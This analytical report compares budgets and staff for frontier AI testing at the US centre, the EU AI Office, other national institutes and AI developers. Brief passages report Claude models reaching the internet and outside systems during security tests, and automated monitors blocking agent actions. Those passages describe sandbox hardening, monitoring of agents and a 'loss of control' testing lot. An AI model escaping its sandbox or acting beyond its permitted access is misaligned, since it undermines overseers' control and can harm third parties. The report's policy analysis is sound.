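NIST's own plan supports the model's overall cost per post. It budgets $472,000 for each new post, only 4% more than the model's $454,000, although it assumes lower salaries and more spending on contracts and equipment. If the centre has about 23 people now, the 34 new posts would bring it to 57, the size of the limited centre. The Institute for Progress notes that the $27 million request is close to its own lower estimate.

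### How far the assumptions hold

The largest item in the model depends on how long tests last. The Institute for Progress expects most tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers could build them in the first few years and then move to other work, such as running them.

This is plausible for some parts of a test, such as a secure computer network on which models attempt attacks. It is much less plausible for fixed sets of questions, which stop being informative once most models answer them correctly. Security tests also become outdated because attackers change their methods. NIST told its advisers that security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are against attackers who adapt. The centre responded by building a system that keeps searching for new attacks, and that system needs engineers for as long as it runs.

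If tests soon stop being useful, the $84 million would stay the same at first, but the staff the centre expected to redeploy would not be available. Suppose it had planned to move half of the people who develop evaluations and standards. Their staff cost is $12.3 million a year, and replacing them would cost about $16 million, including overheads, contracts and computing. An equipped centre would then need around $100 million.

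The model's computing budget is also low. The equipped centre's $5.7 million is less than 7% of its total, and the limited centre would have only $1.8 million. Long tasks with repeated attempts can use a lot of computing, and the Institute for Progress itself says that elicitation takes experiments with different set-ups. The next table keeps staff the same and changes only the share for computing.

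| Computing, as a share of staff and overhead costs | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, as in the model | $26 million | $84 million |
| 25% | $30 million | $96 million |
| 50% | $35 million | $114 million |

Spending a low share of the budget on computing may still be enough if developers supply the computing for tests of their own models. In March the centre had agreements with three frontier developers that gave it privileged access to models before and after release. It gets no such help with Chinese open-weight models, which it has to run on its own or rented machines. The $350,000 per employee may also include some computing, since NIST's running costs cover equipment and utilities. The computing estimate is probably too low, but even a 25% share would raise the budget by only about 14%.

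The assumption about shared work has more evidence behind it. Under the model, other departments would help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and the TRAINS taskforce already brings many of the right agencies together. But sharing mainly moves the cost to another budget, and the centre still needs staff to coordinate partners that have their own priorities. Relations within the government are also sometimes difficult. In CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason to move the centre's leadership.

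The salary assumption is the model's other weak point. At $195,200, it is almost the same as the UK institute's pay ceiling, which has not made recruitment easy. A 10% rise in the cost of each employee would raise the budget by 10%, or $8.4 million for the equipped centre. That is more than the model's computing budget, so errors in estimating pay could matter as much as errors in estimating computing costs.

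### Obernolte's $100 million and other routes to more money

A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for it, $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. Appropriators would still have to supply the money. The bill's main sponsor is Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. A House committee approved it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

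Obernolte thinks the bill's figure of $20 million is too low. At the July hearing he said the centre would need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. He had proposed that amount in an amendment in June but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment. His figure came without a breakdown, so its closeness to the $84 million is little evidence that either is right. In the cost model, $100 million would pay for about 220 people, compared with 44 for the bill's $20 million.

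Much of the support for a larger budget comes from groups with an interest in AI policy. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including the Institute for Progress, the software company Workday and Carnegie Mellon University, wrote to House appropriators asking for more than the current $10 million, but did not name a sum. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money, according to ABC News. A developer may want a competent tester in government, or may prefer one federal tester to several state regulators, so its support is weak evidence of how much money the centre needs.

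The administration could find some money without a larger appropriation. The Institute for Progress suggests moving funds from NIST's research account, about 70% of which it considers flexible, or using a Commerce Department fund for one-off investments. Other agencies could also pay the centre for evaluations. But raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take almost 9% of NIST's 2026 laboratory funding, which had already fallen by $13.25 million from the year before, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* of March 2026.

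Congress has also limited such transfers. MeriTalk reported that, under the 2026 deal, agencies needed congressional approval to move money to create a programme, or to cut a programme's staff or funding by more than 5%. Shifting a few million dollars to the centre would probably be possible, but paying for the equipped version this way would mean taking money from other NIST laboratories, with the agreement of the lawmakers who had funded them.

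### The case for a small centre

A small centre can achieve a lot if others do much of the work. NIST lists agreements with the evaluation group METR, the research organisation RAND, SecureBio, several universities and others, and has a consortium of more than 290 organisations. Scale AI, for example, worked on DualChem, which FedScoop described as an aid for government agencies. The Institute for Progress assigns few staff to general tests of ability in either version of the centre, because industry already does them well. On this view, the government should pay mainly for what outsiders can't do, such as tests that use classified information.

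There are also practical reasons to grow slowly. NIST left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in 2025, and it expected the new posts to be filled, on average, for only about three-quarters of 2027. If Congress gave the centre $84 million next year, the centre would have to grow from perhaps 25 people to 185 without a permanent director. Much of the money would probably go unspent or pay contractors whom the centre had too few experts to supervise. Obernolte's decision to withdraw his amendment therefore makes sense.

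The case for slow growth does not justify a flat budget, however. The government needs its own experts to judge whether an outside partner's test is any good, especially when the partner also sells services to developers. If two or three of those experts leave, a centre of 25 may no longer be able to test for a particular risk. Inflation also reduces what a flat $10 million can buy. The $27 million request seems a sensible next step, because NIST has already specified the posts and the centre could plausibly fill them within a year or two. The case for $84 million or $100 million is weaker until the centre has shown that it can recruit and keep the staff those budgets would fund.

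## What resources do the EU AI Office and other national institutes have?

The EU AI Office had about 145 staff in August 2026, several times as many as the US centre, but only about 35 to 40 worked in its AI Safety unit, which evaluates frontier models. The office has no separate testing budget. The European Commission pays the office's staff from several budget lines and buys technical work through tenders, one worth €9.08 million. Canada, Japan and five other countries have also set up institutes, most of them inside an existing ministry, agency or university.

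### The AI Office's staff since 2024

In early 2024 the Commission told member states that the EU AI Office would need about 100 people, 80 of them new recruits and 20 transferred from the Commission's own departments, according to Euronews (2024). By late May the Commission was promising more than 140 staff from the office's first day of work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

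The office took about two years to reach that size. In December 2024 it had around 85 people, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who had helped negotiate the AI Act. A year after the launch, *The European AI Office*, on the EU portal data.europa.eu, put the figure at more than 100 experts. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and wanted to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160.

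Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in 2026 that the EU AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). She was replying to a Polish MEP who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model.

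Press reports from around 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its full enforcement powers, give slightly lower staff numbers for the unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, reported 37. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Commission official put the whole office at about 145 people, and the AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimated that about 35 of them worked on the most capable models.

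| Date | Staff | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 100 | Whole office, planned | Euronews |
| May 2024 | more than 140 | Whole office, planned | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | about 85 | Whole office | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | "Experts" in the whole office | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | Whole office | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | more than 140 | Whole office | Pisonero Hernández |
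| 2026, before August | over 40 | AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | AI Safety unit | Stan |
| Early August 2026 | 37 | AI Safety unit | tportal |
| August 2026 | about 145 | Whole office | Dagens PS |

Virkkunen may have counted secondees or people who had accepted a job but not yet started, or a few staff may have left by late July. The gap is only about four people, so it hardly affects comparisons. On any of these figures, the safety unit makes up 25% to 30% of the office.

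Virkkunen said that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which puts the technical staff at about 20 or more. They can also call on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that houses the AI Office, and on that department's own cybersecurity unit. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos.

The office grew by about 60 people between December 2024 and August 2026, or three a month net of departures. In August 2026 it was about 15 short of the 160 staff it had hoped to reach by the end of 2025.

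### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The office's 2025 job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. EU staff pay little tax, so their take-home pay compares better with the UK institute's than the advertised salaries suggest. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but don't compete in AI. The Commission can't easily make exceptions because its pay scales are rigid.

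The requirement that Commission staff be EU citizens further limits the pool of candidates. The UK institute, by contrast, can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. There is also pressure to balance hiring across the 27 member states, which András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, believes is an unspoken political wish, not a formal rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface pointed out that Europe has few such experts to begin with, and many move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

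Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants more staff for the office and also funds Transformer's publisher. But the office's vacancies suggest he is right. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole office, also led the unit. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn.

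The office has had some success in recruiting. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in March and July 2024, and the safety unit's early staff included people from the University of Oxford, Google and the UK institute. At least two members of the office left for similar employers in 2025.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes the latest recruitment drive. Candidates had until 8 September to fill in a form and also had to register in a separate EU staff database. They need thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. When a post becomes vacant, officials search their list for the best matches, who may then have to sit multiple-choice tests and attend an interview. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years.

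An engineer with an offer from a developer is unlikely to wait through all this for a one-year contract. The six-year limit will take longer to cause problems, but it means the unit will regularly lose contract staff just as they have gained experience testing several generations of models.

### The extra posts under the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, will give the office more staff and more work. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the EU institutions reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the office would supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, instead of national authorities doing so.

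The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time equivalents, 15 from reassigned staff and 38 from additional staff. These figures come from the proposal, and the final law may need more or fewer.

Most of the work concerns finished products. Staff will check companies' documents, handle complaints and serious incidents, supervise real-world trials and impose penalties. From 2028 they will also run a sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out systems before selling them. The Commission expects this work to strengthen its evaluations of the underlying models, since the same company will often supply both the model and the product. Even so, not all 38 posts should be added to the safety unit's headcount.

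On 31 July 2026, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are most likely the 38 posts in the Omnibus proposal. The summer recruitment drive for about 40 contract agents, to start during 2027, probably covers many of the same posts, so adding 38 and 40 to get 78 new staff would be a mistake.

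The Commission can also postpone or cancel the 40 jobs, depending on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The jobs are mainly in the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, and are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The Commission has not decided how many of each it will hire. If it divided the jobs evenly, only ten would go to technology specialists, and some of them would investigate breaches of the law instead of testing models.

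### Why there is no single EU testing budget

Unlike the UK institute, the AI Office has no budget line of its own, because it is part of a Commission department and draws on several sources of money. For example, the financial statement attached to the Omnibus proposal splits the 2027 cost of the 53 posts between the Commission's administrative budget and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

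| Planned cost in 2027 | Where the money comes from | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 officials | Administrative budget | €0.940 million |
| Other costs of the officials | Administrative budget | €0.025 million |
| 48 contract agents and national secondees | Digital Europe, support line | €4.858 million |
| Other administrative costs | Digital Europe, support line | €1.425 million |
| Operational spending | Digital Europe, AI line | €0.500 million |
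| Total | | €7.748 million |

Little of this money is new. The Commission planned to take the Digital Europe share from the programme's existing budget, so other digital projects would receive less. In 2024 it had told member states not to expect additional financing for the office in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how it would redistribute the funds.

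The table allows a rough estimate of the safety unit's cost. A contract agent or secondee costs about €101,000 a year and an official €188,000. At those rates, a unit of 36 to 41 people would cost between €3.6 million and €7.7 million a year. The tender for outside help adds about €3 million a year, if the Commission spends it evenly over three years. Together, the unit and its contractors would cost roughly €7 million to €11 million a year. This estimate leaves out office space, most computing and help from other Commission departments, so the full cost is higher.

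Transformer gave a much larger figure, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. It reported that the AI Office had €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million the UK institute started with. Transformer did not break down the €46.5 million or say what period it covered, and the British sum was start-up money, so the comparison is a weak guide to yearly spending on testing.

### What the Commission buys through tenders

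The main contract for outside testing is called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, and the Commission divided it into six lots that bidders could win separately. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, gives values for the first four lots, which leaves €2.28 million for the other two.

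| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber attacks | €2.0 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 and 6 | Sociotechnical risks; software for testing agents | €2.28 million together |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice sets out similar work for the first five lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how a model could cause harm and to set thresholds for concern. They then build new evaluations, which remain private to the Commission, and adapt public ones to the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template, and regularly brief the office on new models and methods. The Commission can also order more demanding work, including red-teaming (deliberate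 attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies.

Lot 6 pays for the shared equipment: software, cloud support and methods for running complex tests in which a model acts as an agent.

A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the first lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks, with three further subcontractors. The work will last three years, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI, as a subcontractor, will also do red-teaming for the lot on manipulation.

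The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. The contract began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Technopolis had earlier helped the office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models, so it already knew the rules its evaluations will help to enforce.

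Tenders help the Commission avoid some of its hiring problems. It can pay a contractor more than its own salary scales allow, and the contractor's experts don't have to be EU citizens. Academics at the University of Oxford, for example, are working on the Technopolis project.

The sums are small, however. €1.8 million over three years is €600,000 a year, which would pay for about six contract agents at the Commission's rates. FAR.AI and its five partners and subcontractors have to share that money and cover four kinds of threat. One uplift study with many participants could use up a large part of it. Like the US centre, the office needs its own experts to check contractors' results, especially if it wants to rely on them in a legal dispute with a developer.

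### Voss's comparison with the UK institute

In his article of 20 December 2024, Voss wrote that only around 30 of the AI Office's 85 staff worked specifically on implementing the AI Act, while the UK institute seemed to have grown to over 150 staff. He concluded that the UK, which had no such law to implement, already had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI.

Voss's ratio of five compares 150 staff at the UK institute, which appears to be its total, with only 30 at the AI Office. The 30 excludes everyone at the AI Office who worked on international coordination, AI for public benefit and similar subjects. Using total staff for both bodies would give a ratio of about 1.8.

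Neither number measures how many people could test a model. The UK institute said in August 2025 that it had around 250 staff, of whom about 90 were technical. If the share was the same in late 2024, about 54 of its 150 staff were technical. The AI Office recruited 27 technology specialists in 2024, though some may not have started by December and not all worked on frontier models. On these assumptions, the UK had at least twice as many technical staff as the EU, which is a large lead but well short of five to one.

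The 30 EU staff also had a much broader job. The AI Act covers banned practices, high-risk products and transparency as well as frontier models, and part of the team was writing guidance and a code of practice. So the British lead in frontier testing alone may have been larger than two to one. Voss was right that the EU team was smaller. By his figure, it had only 30 people eight months before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

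Voss wanted the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit to have more than 200 staff between them by the end of 2025. He based his figure on Virkkunen's promise to expand the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to 200. This was a political argument for equal treatment rather than an estimate of how many staff the work required.

Others have since named lower targets. Dagens PS reported that supervising the most capable models would probably take over 150 people. In September 2026 eight think tanks called for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, up from 36, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Reaching 160 by the end of 2030 would take about 2.4 more people a month. The whole office has recently grown by about three a month, so at that rate most of its new staff would have to go to enforcement. Criticism continued in October,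 when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported complaints about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### How seven other countries organise their institutes

Other governments have set up different kinds of institutes, and how to interpret an institute's budget or headcount depends largely on which kind it is. Some are research laboratories, while others coordinate existing organisations or write guidance and standards, and may need only a small permanent staff.

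| Country | Where the institute sits | Form | Launch or announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal industry ministry, with research through CIFAR and the National Research Council | Government office that funds research | November 2024 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Guidance and standards office | February 2024 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | University research centre | May 2024 |
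| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Research laboratory | November 2024 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, with universities and research institutes | Network | January 2025 |
| Australia | Federal industry department | Government unit | November 2025 |
| France | Existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria | Network | January 2025 |

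Canada launched its institute with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. Australia announced A$29.9 million to set up its own. Later budgets may have changed these initial sums, and neither was only for testing frontier models. Part of the Canadian money, for instance, goes to academic research.

France's institute brings together existing organisations without creating a new legal body. These organisations have their own staff, laboratories and budgets, so most of the people who do the institute's work remain on their payrolls. Counting only the coordinating team would understate France's capacity, while counting all the members' staff would include thousands of people who never test an AI model. The staff of India's network of universities and research institutes are difficult to count for the same reason.

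An institute's position is clearer when it belongs to a larger organization, but its resources are still hard to measure. South Korea's institute can use its host's engineers and computers, and Singapore's can draw on a university. The host's accounts may not separate these contributions from its other work. Japan's institute has guides on evaluation and red-teaming that can help companies test their own systems, but the number of people who write such guides is weak evidence of how many frontier models the institute could examine itself.

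## What do frontier developers disclose about safety spending and evaluation staff?

No frontier developer publishes its yearly spending on safety or the number of people who test its models. Anthropic has disclosed the most. It had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, and it reported that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026. OpenAI's accounts are still confidential, while Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, publish accounts that cover much larger businesses. Most staff figures come from press reports about single teams.

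Companies use "safety" for at least four kinds of work: evaluation, alignment research, safeguards and security. Safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, limit misuse of a released model. Security protects the company's systems and its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. An engineer who makes those files harder to steal is doing useful safety work but should not be counted as a tester.

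### Anthropic's audited accounts

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files with the US market regulator before selling shares to the public. Its annual accounts must be audited, though half-year figures usually are not. Anthropic's S-1 is the first from a company whose main business is frontier models.

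The $12.65 billion comes from an earlier draft that Reuters saw, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). It fits the other figures for the year, since revenue of about $4.6 billion plus the operating loss of $8.06 billion, which The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* took from the same draft, gives almost exactly that total. The public version has the same revenue and computing bill, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi.

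| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating expenses | $12.65 billion | about $17.0 billion (revenue plus operating loss) |
| Operating loss | $8.06 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Safety spending | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Computing made up 58% of operating expenses in 2025. The other $5.3 billion paid for staff, sales and everything else.

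Some larger sums reported in the press are poor guides to what Anthropic spends. Its net loss for 2025 was almost $42 billion, but about $34 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. The Korea Times article also says Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure obligations in the coming year, which is hard to believe of a company that spent $8.95 billion in six months. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, described cloud agreements of about $450 billion that run for seven to ten years. The $518 billion is probably a total over several years that was mistaken for a yearly sum, as with the UK institute's £240 million.

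Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft, according to The Indian Express. It told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers. The main cost categories in its accounts are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Evaluators' salaries and the computing for their tests probably fall under research and development, where they are mixed with the far larger cost of training models.

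Anthropic's IPO filing contains one commitment with a sum attached, $200 million for work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. None of this money is for testing models.

### What 6% of research computing is worth

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing regular figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much research AI does, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that from 13 to 20 July, 6% of the computing for AI research and development went to safety work such as alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of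 what happens inside a model).

The share was 12% for research that AI agents carried out. That is 12% of a different and smaller total, so the two percentages can't be added.

Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted computing as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Safety research also usually needs less computing than training a large model, since a team can study a finished model for months on a small part of the machines that trained it. The 6% may therefore understate how much of Anthropic's research effort goes to safety.

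A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of computing, and a training run using 40 units ends. If nothing replaces it, the safety share rises to 10% even though the amount of safety work hasn't changed. Anthropic can only show a trend by publishing the figure for many weeks.

To put a dollar value on the 6%, we need the cost of Anthropic's research computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* started from the $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 and subtracted $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $640 million for free use of Claude, Anthropic's model. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Some of that own use, such as by its sales or legal teams, will not be research, so the table uses three assumptions.

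| Research as a share of the $5.93 billion | Research computing | Safety work at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $5.93 billion | $356 million |
| Three-quarters | $4.45 billion | $267 million |
| Half | $2.97 billion | $178 million |

Over a full year, that comes to between $360 million and $710 million of computing for safety. The estimate assumes that the week in July was typical of the months before it and that an hour of computing costs the same for every kind of research. Safety teams might use older and cheaper chips, which would lower the total. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides how much computing goes to training, research and serving customers.

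Evaluations use only part of the safety computing, and nobody outside the company knows how much. They would cost between $36 million and $71 million a year if they used a tenth of it, and between $180 million and $360 million if they used half.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI risks. That could be true of its researchers' time even if it is not true of its computing. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check figures such as the 6%. Until they do, the 6% is the company's own measurement.

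### Anthropic's safety staff

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is the group most similar to a state testing body. It tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attacks and biology. Fortune put it at about 15 researchers in September 2025. That figure excludes the company's alignment and interpretability researchers, its safeguards and security teams, and the engineers who build the systems that tests run on. The figure is also more than a year old, and Anthropic has grown quickly since.

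In July 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that hundreds of employees were assessing risks and fixing weaknesses, according to Arab 48's *أنثروبيك" توظّف خبراء لمنع "كلود" من تقديم إرشادات لصنع الأسلحة* (2026). "Hundreds" could mean 200 to 900 people, or 4% to 17% of the roughly 5,300 staff Anthropic had at the end of September. The figure includes both people who find problems and people who fix them, and the second group may well be larger.

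Anthropic has since moved many more people into safety work. On 31 August it announced that it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It had paused its external cyber evaluations for several weeks after Claude models reached the internet and other organisations' systems during security tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* described the engineers as seconded, which suggests that some will return to their old jobs.

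The company's security plans at the time included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, retiring old services, and reducing the number of accounts that can reach model weights or customer data. It was also strengthening its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems used to test models. Evaluators need secure sandboxes, so some of this work makes testing safer. But product engineers on loan to a security team do not design evaluations or judge their results, so counting the 150 as evaluators would be a mistake.

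A second group of moves came in the autumn. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had shifted dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. On 30 November Amodei said that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, would follow. He also delayed training of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by then.

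These people are probably more useful for research on models than product engineers would be, because they know how the company trains its models. Evaluation is not one of the four listed destinations. However, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the moves, argues that the risk of misuse depends partly on how developers test their safeguards, so some of the staff may end up doing tests.

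| Date | Number | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 15 | Frontier Red Team | Fortune |
| July 2026 | "hundreds" | Staff who assess risks or fix weaknesses | Arab 48 |
| August 2026 | about 150 | Product engineers moved to security | CNA |
| September 2026 | about 5,300 | All staff | thezvi |
| By November 2026 | dozens | Technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Mathur |
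| From 30 November 2026 | more than 100 | Further staff moving to the same areas | Mathur |

Monitoring is safety work that takes people and computing but tests no new model. In August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Automated monitors screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. People have to work out whether the blocks were justified, and one company may count their hours as "safety" while another counts them as "operations".

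Headcounts are also a weaker measure of capacity when AI does part of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine Claude agents ran a safety research project from start to finish, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings in a common forum. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in a week.

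That is about $22 per agent-hour, far less than a researcher costs. But this was Anthropic's own demonstration on one problem with a clear score, which much evaluation work lacks. An expert still has to decide, for example, whether a model's chemistry advice would help a novice. The demonstration is good evidence that a small team can now run many more experiments, but weaker evidence that it can judge the results faster.

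### OpenAI's staff and its 2023 computing pledge

OpenAI's Preparedness team tests models for the severe risks the company tracks, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. Other groups work on alignment, product safeguards and security. OpenAI does not publish the size of any of these groups.

The best-known count of safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in spring 2024. He told Fortune that August that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), and that only about 16 were left. Part of his count relied on what he knew of departures after his own. It covered people who worked on long-term risks, including alignment researchers, and left out most staff who dealt with the misuse of existing products. The count is too old to describe OpenAI in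 2026.

OpenAI has made the largest pledge of computing power for safety of any developer. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

OpenAI's 20% promise covered only the computing it had secured by mid-2023, not later purchases. Suppose the company spread that 20% evenly over the four years, while its yearly computing started at the mid-2023 total and doubled each year. OpenAI would keep its promise, but the team's share of its computing would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

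OpenAI seems to have given the team much less computing than it promised. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement agrees with the anonymous accounts, though former staff can have their own reasons to criticise a company. OpenAI never published figures that would show how much computing the team received.

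OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share offering and pushed the listing to 2027, so the public can't yet see its audited costs. The experience with Anthropic suggests that OpenAI's prospectus will omit safety spending unless the regulator or investors ask for it.

OpenAI has given figures for some of its other pledges, including £5.6 million for the UK institute's Alignment Project. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, committed $25 billion in October 2025 to health research and to what it calls AI resilience. It did not set a deadline for spending the money or say how it would divide it between the two. Neither pledge funds OpenAI's own evaluation team.

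OpenAI has become more open about its results than about its resources. In September 2026 it said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released six. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which notes that developers rarely share such data. Staff numbers should be easier to publish than figures this close to the developers' core business.

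### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's main group working on severe risks is its AGI Safety and Alignment team. Its Frontier Safety subteam develops and runs tests for dangerous capabilities, while other parts of the team work on alignment and interpretability. In August 2024, Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, wrote on an online forum that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. When asked how large the team was, he said any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. That range excluded people working on the safety of current products.

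Shah's answer is unusually helpful because it includes a margin of error. Although he ran the team, he could not give a single number, and his range of 30 to 50 people is 40 plus or minus 25%. Only some of them were evaluators.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published audited accounts for years, but safety spending is hard to identify in them. Alphabet spent $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024, including work on search, phones, cloud computing and self-driving cars. Even a safety budget of $500 million would be only about 1% of that total.

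Meta spent about $44 billion on research and development in 2024, but that total includes work on virtual-reality headsets, and the company publishes no number for the staff who evaluate its frontier models. A company total for "safety" could easily include the large number of people Meta has long employed to moderate its social networks.

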